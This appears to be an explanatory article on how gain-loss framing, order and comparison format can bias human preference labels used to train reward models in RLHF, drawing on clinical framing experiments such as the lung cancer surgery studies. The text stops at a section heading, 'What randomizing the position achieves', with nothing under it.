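# Framing effects in human preference data used to train language models

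## What is a framing effect, and where can it enter preference data?

A framing effect occurs when people state a different preference because the presentation changed, although the relevant facts did not. In the usual medical example, people are far more likely to agree to a procedure when they hear that 90% of patients are alive five years later than when they hear that 10% are dead, according to the preface of *The Construction of Preference* (2006), a research collection edited by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. Medical researchers have studied such effects for more than forty years. Developers of large language models now face a version of the same problem because they train their models partly on preference data, which records people's judgments about model answers, usually about which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

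### From one judgment to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to have a heart operation their surgeon has offered. The language model writes two answers, both recommending the operation. In answer A, it writes that 90 of every 100 patients are alive five years later. In answer B, it writes that 10 of every 100 have died by then. Answer A also includes some questions to ask the surgeon. An annotator, a person who judges model answers for preference data, is asked to choose the more helpful answer. The annotator reads the two side by side and chooses A.

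The developer stores that click as a row containing the prompt, the two answers and a record that the annotator chose A. The developer uses many thousands of these rows to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The row is the same whatever the annotator's reason for choosing A. If the annotator chose A because of the questions for the surgeon, the language model moves a little toward offering such questions. If the annotator chose A because "alive" reads more pleasantly than "died", it may move toward quoting survival figures.

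*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three assumptions behind this pipeline: that the annotator has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. Most research on disagreement concerns the pooling, while framing concerns the earlier step, in which one task is meant to capture one person's preference.

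To get from clicks to scores, developers need a rule that connects them. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, describes as the backbone of reward modeling. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, that an annotator picks A. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every reward would not change the probabilities. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 75 of 100 annotators pick A, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 75/25, about 1.10.

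The formula has no term for the instruction, the layout or the response scale, so using it means assuming that the value of an answer to a given prompt does not depend on how annotators were asked about it. If the developer showed the same pair to another 100 annotators with a different layout and only 60 picked A, the best-fitting difference in reward would be the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. That is less than half the earlier difference, although the texts are the same.

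Inconsistency alone does not break the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a common extension that multiplies the reward difference by a coefficient for the annotator's reliability. It also points out that noisy choices can be more informative than perfectly reliable ones, because how often people pick the worse answer indicates how close the two are. A framing effect differs from noise because it shifts many annotators' choices in the same direction. If b is the size of that shift, the log-odds of choosing A are r(A) − r(B) + b. Data from a single presentation determine only this sum, so collecting more labels in the same way makes the estimate of the sum more precise but does not separate b from the reward difference.

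Researchers disagree about how badly the assumption fails. Economists justify a single utility number by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires preferences to satisfy conditions such as completeness and transitivity (anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, partly because preferences depend on context and framing. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the standard picture a reasonable approximation when annotators share an understanding of the criterion, have stable views and work with an interface that does not distort them. They expect this to be true of many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer. Their view fits the heart example better. If answer B gave a dangerous drug dose, few annotators who noticed would choose it under any layout, but when two competent answers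 differ in tone and emphasis, a small change in framing can decide the label.

### How developers use human preferences in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training, the phase that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running tests on a program. For a rubric reward, a language model judges the answer against explicit criteria, and the developer combines the verdicts into one number, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains.

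Developers still use human preferences to train models on tasks whose outcomes a machine cannot check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a machine can check. According to the same paper, preference-based reward models apply broadly, but they need preference labels and can be opaque. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's account of an open model, describes a primary stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, followed by a separate RLHF stage for instruction-following, robustness and the quality of interaction. For the successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a dedicated "alignment teacher", a model trained mainly by RLHF on a blend that includes newly collected preference data. Anthropic states in the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that crowd workers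 help improve its models through preference selection, among other tasks.

Other developers have cut back on human labels. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer before grading it. DeepSeek guides it with rubrics and reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses "RLHF" to mean training against someone else's published reward model, with no new human labels.

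Developers who collect fewer new labels can still be exposed to framing, because reusing a public dataset or reward model brings in any effects of its elicitation. Elicitation is the whole procedure for asking, including wording, layout, order and response scale. For example, the generative reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained on HelpSteer3, a public set of human comparisons, and on votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. The Bradley-Terry form has also remained in use despite the change of architecture. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reasoning judge trained on pairwise preferences with a loss similar to that of an ordinary reward model, which is the logarithm of the formula above.

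Lambert writes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The lack of open data and methods matters more here, because anyone looking for a framing effect has to know what the annotators saw.

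### Three ways in which presentation can change a judgment

Gain-loss framing describes the same outcome by what is gained or by what is lost. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes three types. Attribute framing gives one property a positive or negative label, as the survival figure does. In risky choice framing, people choose between a safer and a riskier option whose outcomes are described as gains or as losses. In goal framing, a message urges an action by naming the benefit of acting or the loss from not acting. A chatbot's medical answers can contain all three, for example in a mortality figure, a comparison of surgery with drugs, and a recommendation to attend screening.

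Most experiments before 2002 showed each frame to a different group of people and compared the groups. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) instead showed 102 participants both frames for all three types of framing, in sessions a week apart, to measure the change within each person. Both designs present the same facts in two ways. Ordinary preference data seldom include both versions, because a developer who wants the most labels for the money has little reason to ask the same thing twice.

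An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the position or sequence of options, attributes or questions. An annotator may favor answer A because it appears on the left, give a side effect more weight when the answer opens with it, or judge the fiftieth comparison of the day differently from the first. Kaufmann and colleagues list several causes of drift over a session: people learn the task, their preferences change as they work, earlier examples serve as anchors, and effort falls with fatigue or boredom. These causes call for different responses. Annotators who have learned the task give better labels, so a difference between early and late labels does not by itself show that the late ones are worse.

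Comparison format covers whether people rate answers singly, choose between them, rank them or reject one, and which options they see together. The preface to *The Construction of Preference* explains that most consumers might prefer a small television to a medium-sized one when those are the only two on offer, yet many favor the medium-sized one when a large one is added. Preference data also depend on the options shown, since, as Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often just the better of those on the screen and may not be correct. Formats vary considerably. Some products collect a thumbs up or down on one answer. Arena lets visitors declare a tie, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that made people favor one answer, which the developers reduced to "A" or "B" before training the reward model.

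### A frame in the answer and a frame in the question

In the heart example, the words "alive" and "died" appear in the answers themselves, so the reward model receives them as input and can attach a score to them. That is not necessarily an error. In the classic experiments, a person sees one wording and decides about an operation, whereas the annotator sees both wordings and decides which text is better. Word choice is a fair part of that judgment, because a frightened patient may be better served by one wording, or by an answer that gives both figures. Preferring the survival wording is therefore not a framing effect in the strict sense. A stricter test would have an annotator compare an answer that recommends surgery with one that recommends drugs. The surgical risk would be stated first as survival and then as mortality, and nothing else would change. If the annotator's choice flips,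 the wording has changed the judgment of the advice.

The question put to the annotator can also be framed. "Choose the answer that would keep more patients safe" and "choose the answer that would put fewer patients at risk" ask for the same thing in gain and loss terms. The reward model never receives the instruction, the layout or the scale, so these can affect it only by changing which texts win. If the loss wording makes annotators pay more attention to warnings, cautious answers will win more often across the whole dataset. The reward model could then learn to favor caution in general, and nobody reading the rows could trace this to the wording. The effect of position depends on how answers are placed. If software shuffles left and right at random, position is unrelated to the content of the texts, and its effect mostly blurs the differences between them. If the newer model's answers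 always appear on the left, a bias toward the left rewards the newer model's style. Experiments on reward models are needed to show which of these possible effects occur.

Most of this would be familiar to survey researchers. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) analyze RLHF as a form of survey research and find that current pipelines fall short of the field's standards. One of these is construct validity, which is whether a question measures what its author intends. Lambert writes that the effect of subtle interface changes on users is not well studied, and calls interface design "more of an art than a science".

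### Preferences that form during the asking

Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review article that shares its title with a later book, that people often build a preference while answering, out of whatever considerations the task brings to mind. Psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence against the view that a biased label is an inaccurate measurement of a preference the annotator already had.

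Rational choice theory depends on two principles. Description invariance requires that a preference stay the same when the options are described in different but equivalent words, and gain-loss framing violates it. Procedure invariance requires that equivalent methods of asking give the same ordering, and effects of comparison format violate it. Slovic writes that without both, no one can represent a person's preferences as the maximization of utility. A reward model is an attempt to represent preferences this way.

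Slovic's main evidence is the preference reversal. In a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets. One bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. When asked to choose, the gamblers split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount to win and adjust downward too little, while people choosing between bets give more weight to the chance of winning.

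Economists tried hard to eliminate the result. David Grether and Charles Plott drew up thirteen possible objections, added special incentives, controlled for order and allowed people to express indifference, but they still found reversals. In a later experiment, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, mostly because people overpriced the long shot. Reversals did disappear in market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotators also repeat their task, but they seldom lose money when their choices contradict their ratings.

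A constructed preference can still be worth learning from. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this may be a weak but real preference and that training on it can be defensible. They distinguish this from two other cases. In one, the annotator has no view and answers only because the form requires an answer. In the other, the label depends on surface wording or presentation order. This is an elicitation artifact, a pattern that comes from how the question was asked and does not reflect what people value, and a reward model should not learn it. A single label is not enough to tell which of the three cases applies. Ghafouri and colleagues find systematic inconsistency in two existing datasets, though framing is not the only cause of inconsistency.

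### How medicine measures preferences

Medicine encountered these problems early because it needs stated preferences. A patient may have to weigh a longer life against incontinence or pain, and a doctor can't use a laboratory test to find out how that patient weighs them. Health services face similar trade-offs on a larger scale when they compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug. They need a common unit for the comparison, usually years of life multiplied by a value for the state of health, where 1 is full health and 0 is death.

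In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options described by attributes, such as treatments that differ in survival, side effects and waiting time. Researchers infer from the choices how much weight people give each attribute. When there are two options, the usual logistic analysis is a Bradley-Terry model with the reward written as a weighted sum of the attributes, so discrete choice experiments are the clinical method most similar to preference data collection.

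The standard gamble measures how much a person values a health state by the risk of death they would accept to be cured of it. The interviewer varies the risk until the person cannot decide between living with the condition and taking the gamble. Someone who reaches that point at a 10% risk of death gives the state a value of 0.9.

The time trade-off uses time instead of risk. People say how many years of life they would give up to be cured of a condition. Someone who finds eight years in full health as good as ten years with the condition values the condition at 8/10, or 0.8.

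On a rating scale, people mark how good a health state is, often on a line from 0 for the worst health they can imagine to 100 for the best. The method is quick and doesn't require people to give anything up. The resulting rating resembles the score an annotator gives a single answer.

These methods will probably disagree even when the same people use them carefully. The standard gamble and the time trade-off have people adjust a number until two options match, while a discrete choice experiment has them pick one. Slovic reviews a problem about two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programs, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the programs equally attractive, and the researchers used each person's figure to infer which program that person would choose. Only 4%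 of these inferred choices were for the program that saved more lives. Choosing led people to give far more weight to the attribute they considered more important.

The analogy between patients and annotators is weak in several places. Patients judge outcomes that they may have to live with, while annotators judge texts and go on to the next pair. The gambling studies offer limited support for the idea that annotators are easier to sway because they have less at stake. Higher stakes lowered the rate of reversals somewhat in one experiment but did not eliminate them in any of the early ones. Texts can also be wrong, and an annotator who knows the facts can check a text against them, while a person weighing pain against survival has no such standard. Annotators also know that they are training a system. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reviews earlier studies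 which found that people sometimes override their own judgment to instill a norm in the model.

Some clinical studies resemble annotation more closely than others. In much of the research on valuing health states, members of the public read a short description of an illness they do not have and judge it for a fee or out of goodwill. An annotator's position is much more like theirs than like that of a patient who must soon decide whether to have an operation.

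## Does describing an outcome as a gain or a loss change the choice?

In the best-known clinical experiment on gain-loss framing, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked 1,153 people to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy (*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, 1982). The participants were 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Some read how many patients survive each treatment, and others read how many die.

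| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

In a study described in Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), participants chose between surgery and radiation. One in ten surgery patients died almost at once, but more were alive after five years than with radiation. When these outcomes were given as survival rates, 18% of participants preferred radiation, compared with 44% when the same outcomes were given as death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among patients, so a developer who hires doctors to judge medical answers can't assume that their expertise removes the effect.

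Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report a smaller gap for the same experiment, equivalent to 25% and 42% choosing radiation. McNeil and colleagues ran several versions, some of which left the treatments unnamed or gave life expectancy instead of the figures above. Tversky and Kahneman's percentages cover fewer than 600 of the 1,153 participants, so the two accounts probably pool different versions. Participants also found surgery more attractive when the treatments were named and when they saw life expectancy.

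### The disease problem and prospect theory

A year earlier, Tversky and Kahneman had published a similar reversal in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). Their participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and chose between two programs. In the gain version, program A saves 200 people. Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the loss version, program C results in 400 deaths. Program D carries a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

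A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. All four leave 200 survivors on average. But most people choose the certain outcome, A, in the gain version and the gamble, D, in the loss version.

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979, explains the reversal by the starting point people use to judge outcomes. People tend to start from 600 deaths and count lives gained when they read "saved", and to start from no deaths and count lives lost when they read "die". Either way, each additional life matters a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600, and 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600.

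Tversky and Kahneman's later work on gambles for money supplies a formula for this. A gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. Taking the stated probabilities at face value, although the full theory also adjusts them, the programs score as follows:

- A, 200 saved for certain: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- B, one-third chance of 600 saved: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93
- C, 400 deaths for certain: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −2.25 × 195 ≈ −439
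- D, two-thirds chance of 600 deaths: −2.25 × 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ −2.25 × 186 ≈ −418

A beats B, and D beats C because its score is less negative. This reversal comes from the exponent. If it were 1, A would tie with B and C with D. People often attribute the reversal to loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than equal gains, but the multiplier of 2.25 that represents loss aversion applies equally to C and D, so it can't change their order.

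Tversky and Kahneman make a related argument about the lung cancer result. They propose that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to 0% has more impact than raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%. Applying the formula to the figures in the table gives a rough estimate of the difference. Surgery's ten early deaths count about 17 points against it in the mortality wording, but only 5 in the survival wording. Its five-year advantage is also larger in the mortality wording, but it grows only from about 7 points to 14. The early deaths therefore gain more weight than the later benefit, and some people switch to radiation.

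Gain wording seems to have opposite effects in the two problems. It makes people avoid the gamble in the disease problem, but makes them more willing to accept the immediate danger of surgery in the cancer problem. Macchi and Zulato treat the cancer problem as risky choice framing with a reversed result, while Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality* (2008), cite it as an example of attribute framing, in which a positive label makes an option look better. Knowing that an answer uses loss terms is therefore not enough to predict whether annotators will favor the bolder or the more cautious advice.

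### Misreading the figures

Some of the lung cancer effect may come from a reading error. When Macchi and Zulato first repeated the experiment, with 150 students in Milan, 81.3% of those who read the survival wording chose surgery, compared with 20.0% of those who read the mortality wording. Several participants in the mortality group said the numbers were wrong. They had added the 10, 32 and 66 deaths after surgery and got 108 deaths among 100 patients, because they did not realize that each figure included the earlier ones. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with the survival wording, which gives the number still alive at each point, as in "Of 100 patients, 68 are alive after a year."

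In a second experiment with 180 students, Macchi and Zulato gave half a revised format. Its mortality wording listed only the new deaths in each period (10 during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years), and its survival wording made it clearer that each group of survivors was part of the previous one. In this format, 73.3% chose surgery in the survival wording and 71.1% in the mortality wording, so the framing effect was gone. The effect remained in the original format, where 64.4% chose surgery in the survival wording and 22.2% in the mortality wording.

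The third experiment gave 430 people only mortality figures. When the text listed cumulative deaths, 17.0% chose surgery, compared with 68.5% when it listed new deaths. About half of the people shown cumulative deaths said the numbers did not add up. Of those in this group who chose radiation, 45.3% justified the choice by its long-term results, which are worse than surgery's.

This is good evidence that the original format misleads people, but it doesn't show how much of the 1982 result came from misreading. The gap in Milan was more than twice as large as the one Tversky and Kahneman report, so misreading may have been more common there. Macchi and Zulato also mention two earlier studies that gave deaths period by period, only one of which still found a framing effect. The cause matters for preference data because clearer text can prevent misreading, but someone who understands the figures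 may still react to the word "die".

### From hypothetical surgery to real decisions

The pooled evidence on surgery supports a moderate effect. *Describing treatment effects to patients. How they are expressed makes a difference*, a systematic review, found that people were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery to other treatments when they read survival figures rather than mortality figures (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). If half of a group chose surgery after reading mortality figures, about three-quarters would choose it after reading survival figures. The effect was less obvious for immunization and health behavior. It was also less convincing, though still present, in the better studies and in studies of actual decisions.

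In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions*, Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 patients and their physicians decided on additional treatment for breast cancer. They expected negative framing to lead patients toward more aggressive treatment, but found no significant association between framing and either the treatment chosen or whether patients followed the physician's recommendation. However, the physicians tended to frame outcomes in much the same way, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect. Its null result is therefore weaker evidence against framing effects than it first appears.

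Results are mixed for goal framing, which health campaigns use when they tell people what they gain by attending screening or lose by staying away. *Effects of Message Framing on Cancer Prevention and Detection Behaviors* (Ainiwaer et al., 2021) pooled randomized trials that compared gain and loss messages about the same cancer topic. According to *The effect of promotional health message framing on the perceived benefit* (Ahadinezhad, Rashvand et al., 2025), it found that loss messages improved detection behavior, but that the benefit weakened over time.

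Ahadinezhad and colleagues also cite evidence against a general effect. A meta-analysis by O'Keefe and Jensen found an advantage for loss messages in breast cancer screening but not in other kinds of screening. Another found no significant advantage for detection behavior in general, and a 2024 field study of text messages by Maltz and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people went for medical checkups. The 1.51 for surgery is therefore not a good estimate of the gain-loss framing effect in general. Language models can write about all of these topics, and the size of any effect on annotators would probably vary by topic too.

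### Contraceptives: a change in what counts

Two studies from 2025 show how wording effects appear when researchers turn choices into numbers, as a reward model does. In *You've Been Framed*, Quaife and Chiandet (2025) ran a discrete choice experiment with 752 women aged 18 to 45 who were using contraception. Each woman made eight choices between two unnamed methods that differed in effectiveness, frequency of use and whether they contained hormones. About half of the women read statements such as "95% of women will not become pregnant in 1 year". The others read that 5% would become pregnant. The software couldn't randomize, so women whose age was an even number saw the positive wording and those whose age was odd saw the negative wording. The two groups had similar characteristics.

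Quaife and Chiandet calculate that effectiveness had 18% more influence on choices in the negative wording. Their printed coefficients give 18% or 22%, depending on which wording is the base. The coefficients imply that each percentage point of effectiveness added about 0.72 to a method's value in the negative wording and 0.59 in the positive wording. Being free of hormones added 2.33. An average woman would therefore give up about 3.2 points of effectiveness for a hormone-free method in the negative wording, and 3.9 points in the positive wording. If the hormone-free method were 3.5 points less effective than the alternative, she would choose it in the positive wording but not in the negative wording.

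Both options used the same framing, so any fixed bonus for pleasant words would have canceled out. The framing instead changed how much weight effectiveness received relative to everything else. In preference data, a similar effect could appear when both answers describe risks in terms of deaths. The annotator might then give safety more weight than clarity or convenience, and randomizing which answer appears on the left would not correct this.

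Quaife and Chiandet also varied the time horizon, this time showing each person both versions. A method that is 95% effective over one year appeared in some choices as 86% effective over three, since 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.86. A percentage point of effectiveness had 10% less influence in the three-year version. This may be because people discount the future. The British guideline rate of 3.5% a year would reduce a benefit by 9.8% over three years, which is close to the result. Another possible explanation is that a three-year risk feels less relevant to a woman's current decision. Also, the 95% and 86% figures are equivalent only if the risk is the same every year and for every woman.

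When the women ranked the three attributes directly, 68% put effectiveness first, and the rankings did not differ significantly between the wordings. A developer who only asked annotators what mattered to them might therefore miss a framing effect in their choices. The sample was young, well educated and partly recruited through Facebook groups, which limits how far the 18% can be generalized.

### Mammograms: persuading people and pleasing them

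Ahadinezhad and colleagues interviewed 354 women aged 40 and over in the parks of Qazvin, Iran. Half read about the benefits of having a mammogram, and half read about the potential losses from not having one. The researchers then asked each woman whether she would have a mammogram at a price chosen at random from $1.17, $3.33 and $9.67. From the answers, they estimated an average willingness to pay of $13.09 in the loss group and $4.74 in the gain group.

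In the loss group, 77.4% of women wanted a mammogram, compared with 50.3% in the gain group. The paper gives the gain group's share as 5.30% in one place, which is almost certainly a misprint for 50.3%. In another, it gives the shares as 38.7% for the loss group and 25.1% for the gain group. These must be percentages of the whole sample, because they add up to 63.8%, the share of all participants who said yes. They correspond to 137 and 89 women, out of 177 in each group, which confirms the 77.4% and 50.3%.

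The difference in demand is therefore large, but not fifteenfold. The $13.09 figure is also somewhat uncertain, because it is higher than any price offered and so relies on extrapolation from the statistical model. The paper's abstract gives $10.68 instead. Nobody had to pay, and women interviewed in a park may well have said yes out of politeness, although this should affect both groups.

The loss text made women more willing to have a mammogram, but they may not have liked reading it. In *Understanding Preferences for Lifestyle-Focused Visual Text Messages in Patients*, Choi, Raeside and colleagues (2021) showed 54 patients with heart or lung disease 16 pairs of picture messages about walking and healthy eating. They asked which message in each pair the patients would prefer to receive, which is much closer to the question an annotator answers. The odds of being chosen were 1.93 times as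 high for messages that explained the benefits of the behavior as for messages that gave no reason. For messages that explained the harm of not doing it, the odds were 0.55 times as high.

Together, the two odds ratios imply that a gain message would beat a loss message about 78% of the time, but that figure combines the effects of wording and design. Choi and colleagues gave the gain messages bright colors and the loss messages dark, dull ones, and many of the patients' comments praised the colors.

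Even so, the contrast with the mammography study shows a risk in learning from preferences. A reward model trained on choices like those of Choi's patients would score cheerful messages highly. If loss messages are better at getting people to attend screening, as they seemed to be in Qazvin, the chatbot would learn to write the more pleasant message instead of the more effective one. The two studies differ in country, illness and task, so they can't establish that this would happen. Persuasion also isn't always the right aim for a chatbot, since a patient deciding whether to be screened may need balanced information more than encouragement.

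### The same experiment with model answers

The most direct counterpart in preference data is a pair of answers that give the same facts, one in survival terms and one in mortality terms, as in the heart example but without the extra questions for the surgeon. For lung surgery, one answer would report that 34 of 100 patients are alive after five years, and the other that 66 are dead. Annotators would choose the better answer, with the order of the two shuffled. If they chose the survival version 70% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model would give it a reward advantage of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, for the wording alone.

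As with Choi's messages, this comparison would measure which wording annotators like. A stricter test would measure whether the wording changes their judgment of the advice. It would pair an answer recommending surgery with one recommending radiation, and give both answers survival figures for half of the annotators and mortality figures for the other half. If the share preferring surgery fell from 75% with survival figures to 58% with mortality figures, the difference in reward would drop from 1.10 to 0.32, although the medical facts had not changed. Macchi and Zulato give these percentages for the 1982 experiment. Annotators are unlikely to reproduce them exactly, because they may also choose an answer for other reasons, such as thinking it is better written.

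None of the clinical experiments above tested annotators of model answers, so a gain-loss effect in preference data can only be inferred from them, and its size is unknown. Choi's patients did a task similar to annotation, so the inference that annotators like positive wording is stronger than the inference that framing changes which medical advice they favor.

### Is a framing effect an error?

Calling these effects errors assumes that the two wordings give people the same information, but Sher and McKenzie argue that they often don't. "80% survive" and "20% die" are logically equivalent, but a speaker chooses between them, and listeners can learn something from the choice. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

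In one experiment, participants rolled a die six times and described the results. The die had either one black side and five white ones, or the reverse. When three of the six rolls came up black, 83% of those whose die had one black side described the outcome in terms of black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected. Other experiments found that listeners pick up on this, and that speakers describing medical treatments are more likely to mention mortality when it is higher than usual.

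Listeners should pay attention to whether an outcome is described as a gain or a loss, because the speaker's choice can be informative. Suppose half of all treatments for a disease are worse than the standard one, and doctors use mortality figures for 60% of the worse treatments and 30% of the better ones. A patient who hears a mortality figure should then raise the probability that the treatment is a worse one from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.15), or about 67%, so it is sensible for the patient to like the treatment less.

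The argument is strongest for attribute framing. For risky choices such as the disease problem, Sher and McKenzie wrote in 2008 that they did not know whether leaked information was important. They did find that 81% of people who preferred the certain program described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Holmes, Wu and colleagues found in *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (2026) that people who are better at working out implied meanings are more susceptible to some framing effects. Their experiments concerned statements such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which implies that boys set the standard, so the results support the general mechanism but not its role in medical decisions.

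McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) add a second objection in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. Even when a wording conveys nothing new, people may not have a complete ranking of their options. Someone might care between two and three times as much about surviving five years as about avoiding an operation, with no more exact ratio in mind. That range is too wide to determine a choice between some pairs of treatments. If the person picks surgery under one wording and radiation under the other, neither choice goes against their values. McKenzie and colleagues also report that participants often don't consider it unreasonable to respond differently to different frames, and that hearing arguments for and against consistency hardly changes their minds.

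Tversky and Kahneman, by contrast, regard description invariance as essential to rational choice and think that people would agree on reflection. Their position seems hard to reject in the second version of the lung cancer test if an annotator has a settled view about surgery and knows how the treatments compare with others. Many annotators will have neither the view nor the knowledge, and the objections apply more strongly to them.

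Whether annotators should infer anything from the wording also depends on who wrote it. A doctor's choice of words may reflect experience with other treatments. A language model's choice might too, if it has learned the habits of medical writers, but it might instead follow the wording of the user's question. Researchers could test whether annotators use the wording to guess how good the treatment is by giving all of them the usual survival rate for the disease. A smaller framing effect would suggest that they had been guessing this way, while an unchanged effect would make the words themselves the more likely cause.

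An annotator can make a reasonable inference from an answer's wording and still produce a bad label. If a developer's software assigns survival and mortality wordings at random, the wording gives no information about the treatment. Annotators who don't know this may mark down the answer that mentions deaths, and the reward model will learn from their choices that that answer's advice was worse.

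## Does the order of presentation change the judgment?

An annotator comparing two answers encounters four kinds of order: which answer comes first, which facts come first in each answer, which question comes first on the form, and where the comparison falls in the day's work.

Psychologists have proposed different mechanisms for these kinds of order. People may give more weight to what they read first (a primacy effect), because they read it more attentively or judge the rest against it. They may also give more weight to what they read last (a recency effect), because they remember it best. Researchers usually use these two effects to explain the influence of answer and attribute position. Earlier questions can influence later ones by bringing a consideration to mind, or through anchoring, in which a number from one question pulls the next answer toward it. Over a long session, people learn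 the task and get tired.

### Which answer comes first

Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI collaboration*, had people play a computer game alongside a software agent, catching moving targets for a joint score. Each participant played a three-minute round with each of two agents, then chose the one they preferred. In the second of two experiments, 93 people did this twice, once choosing straight after playing and once after filling in a questionnaire about both agents. They tended to pick the agent they had played with last when they chose straight away, but the one they had played with first when they filled in the questionnaire before choosing.

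Mayer and colleagues suggest that the latest agent has an advantage when the choice follows immediately, and that a task in between turns attention back to the first. The questionnaire did not meaningfully change which qualities of the agents predicted the choice, so it seems to have changed little besides the position bias. The sample was small, but the 287 participants in the first experiment also leaned toward the first agent, and they had all filled in the questionnaire before choosing. Position may matter less in annotation, because annotators can reread both texts, while players could not replay a finished round. Still, a developer who adds a few rating questions before the final choice could reverse a position bias without knowing it.

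Direct evidence about annotators is scarce. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) combined three public datasets of human comparisons into 27,734 pairs. They report that people chose the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time, while the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging the same pairs, chose it 61.2% of the time. The human figure can't be used to measure position bias, because the researchers randomized the order of the answers after people had made their choices. That would produce a 50% split even if every annotator had always picked the answer on the left. The model judged the answers in the new order, so its 61.2% reflects a real bias.

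The obvious way to measure the bias in people is to show them the same pair again with the positions swapped. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, a study of how to rank translations, ran this test on language models but not on their human annotators, who might have remembered the sentences or their earlier judgments. Developers can keep memory from affecting the result by showing each order to different people, as the early clinical experiments did with gain and loss wordings. This measures the group's average bias but not any one person's.

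Another option is to wait until annotators have forgotten their first judgments. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, asked two annotators to score 250 texts again after four months, on a scale from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Both recognized some of the texts, but neither remembered their original scores for them. A choice between two answers may be easier to remember than a score, so four months might not be long enough for preference data.

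### What randomizing the position achieves

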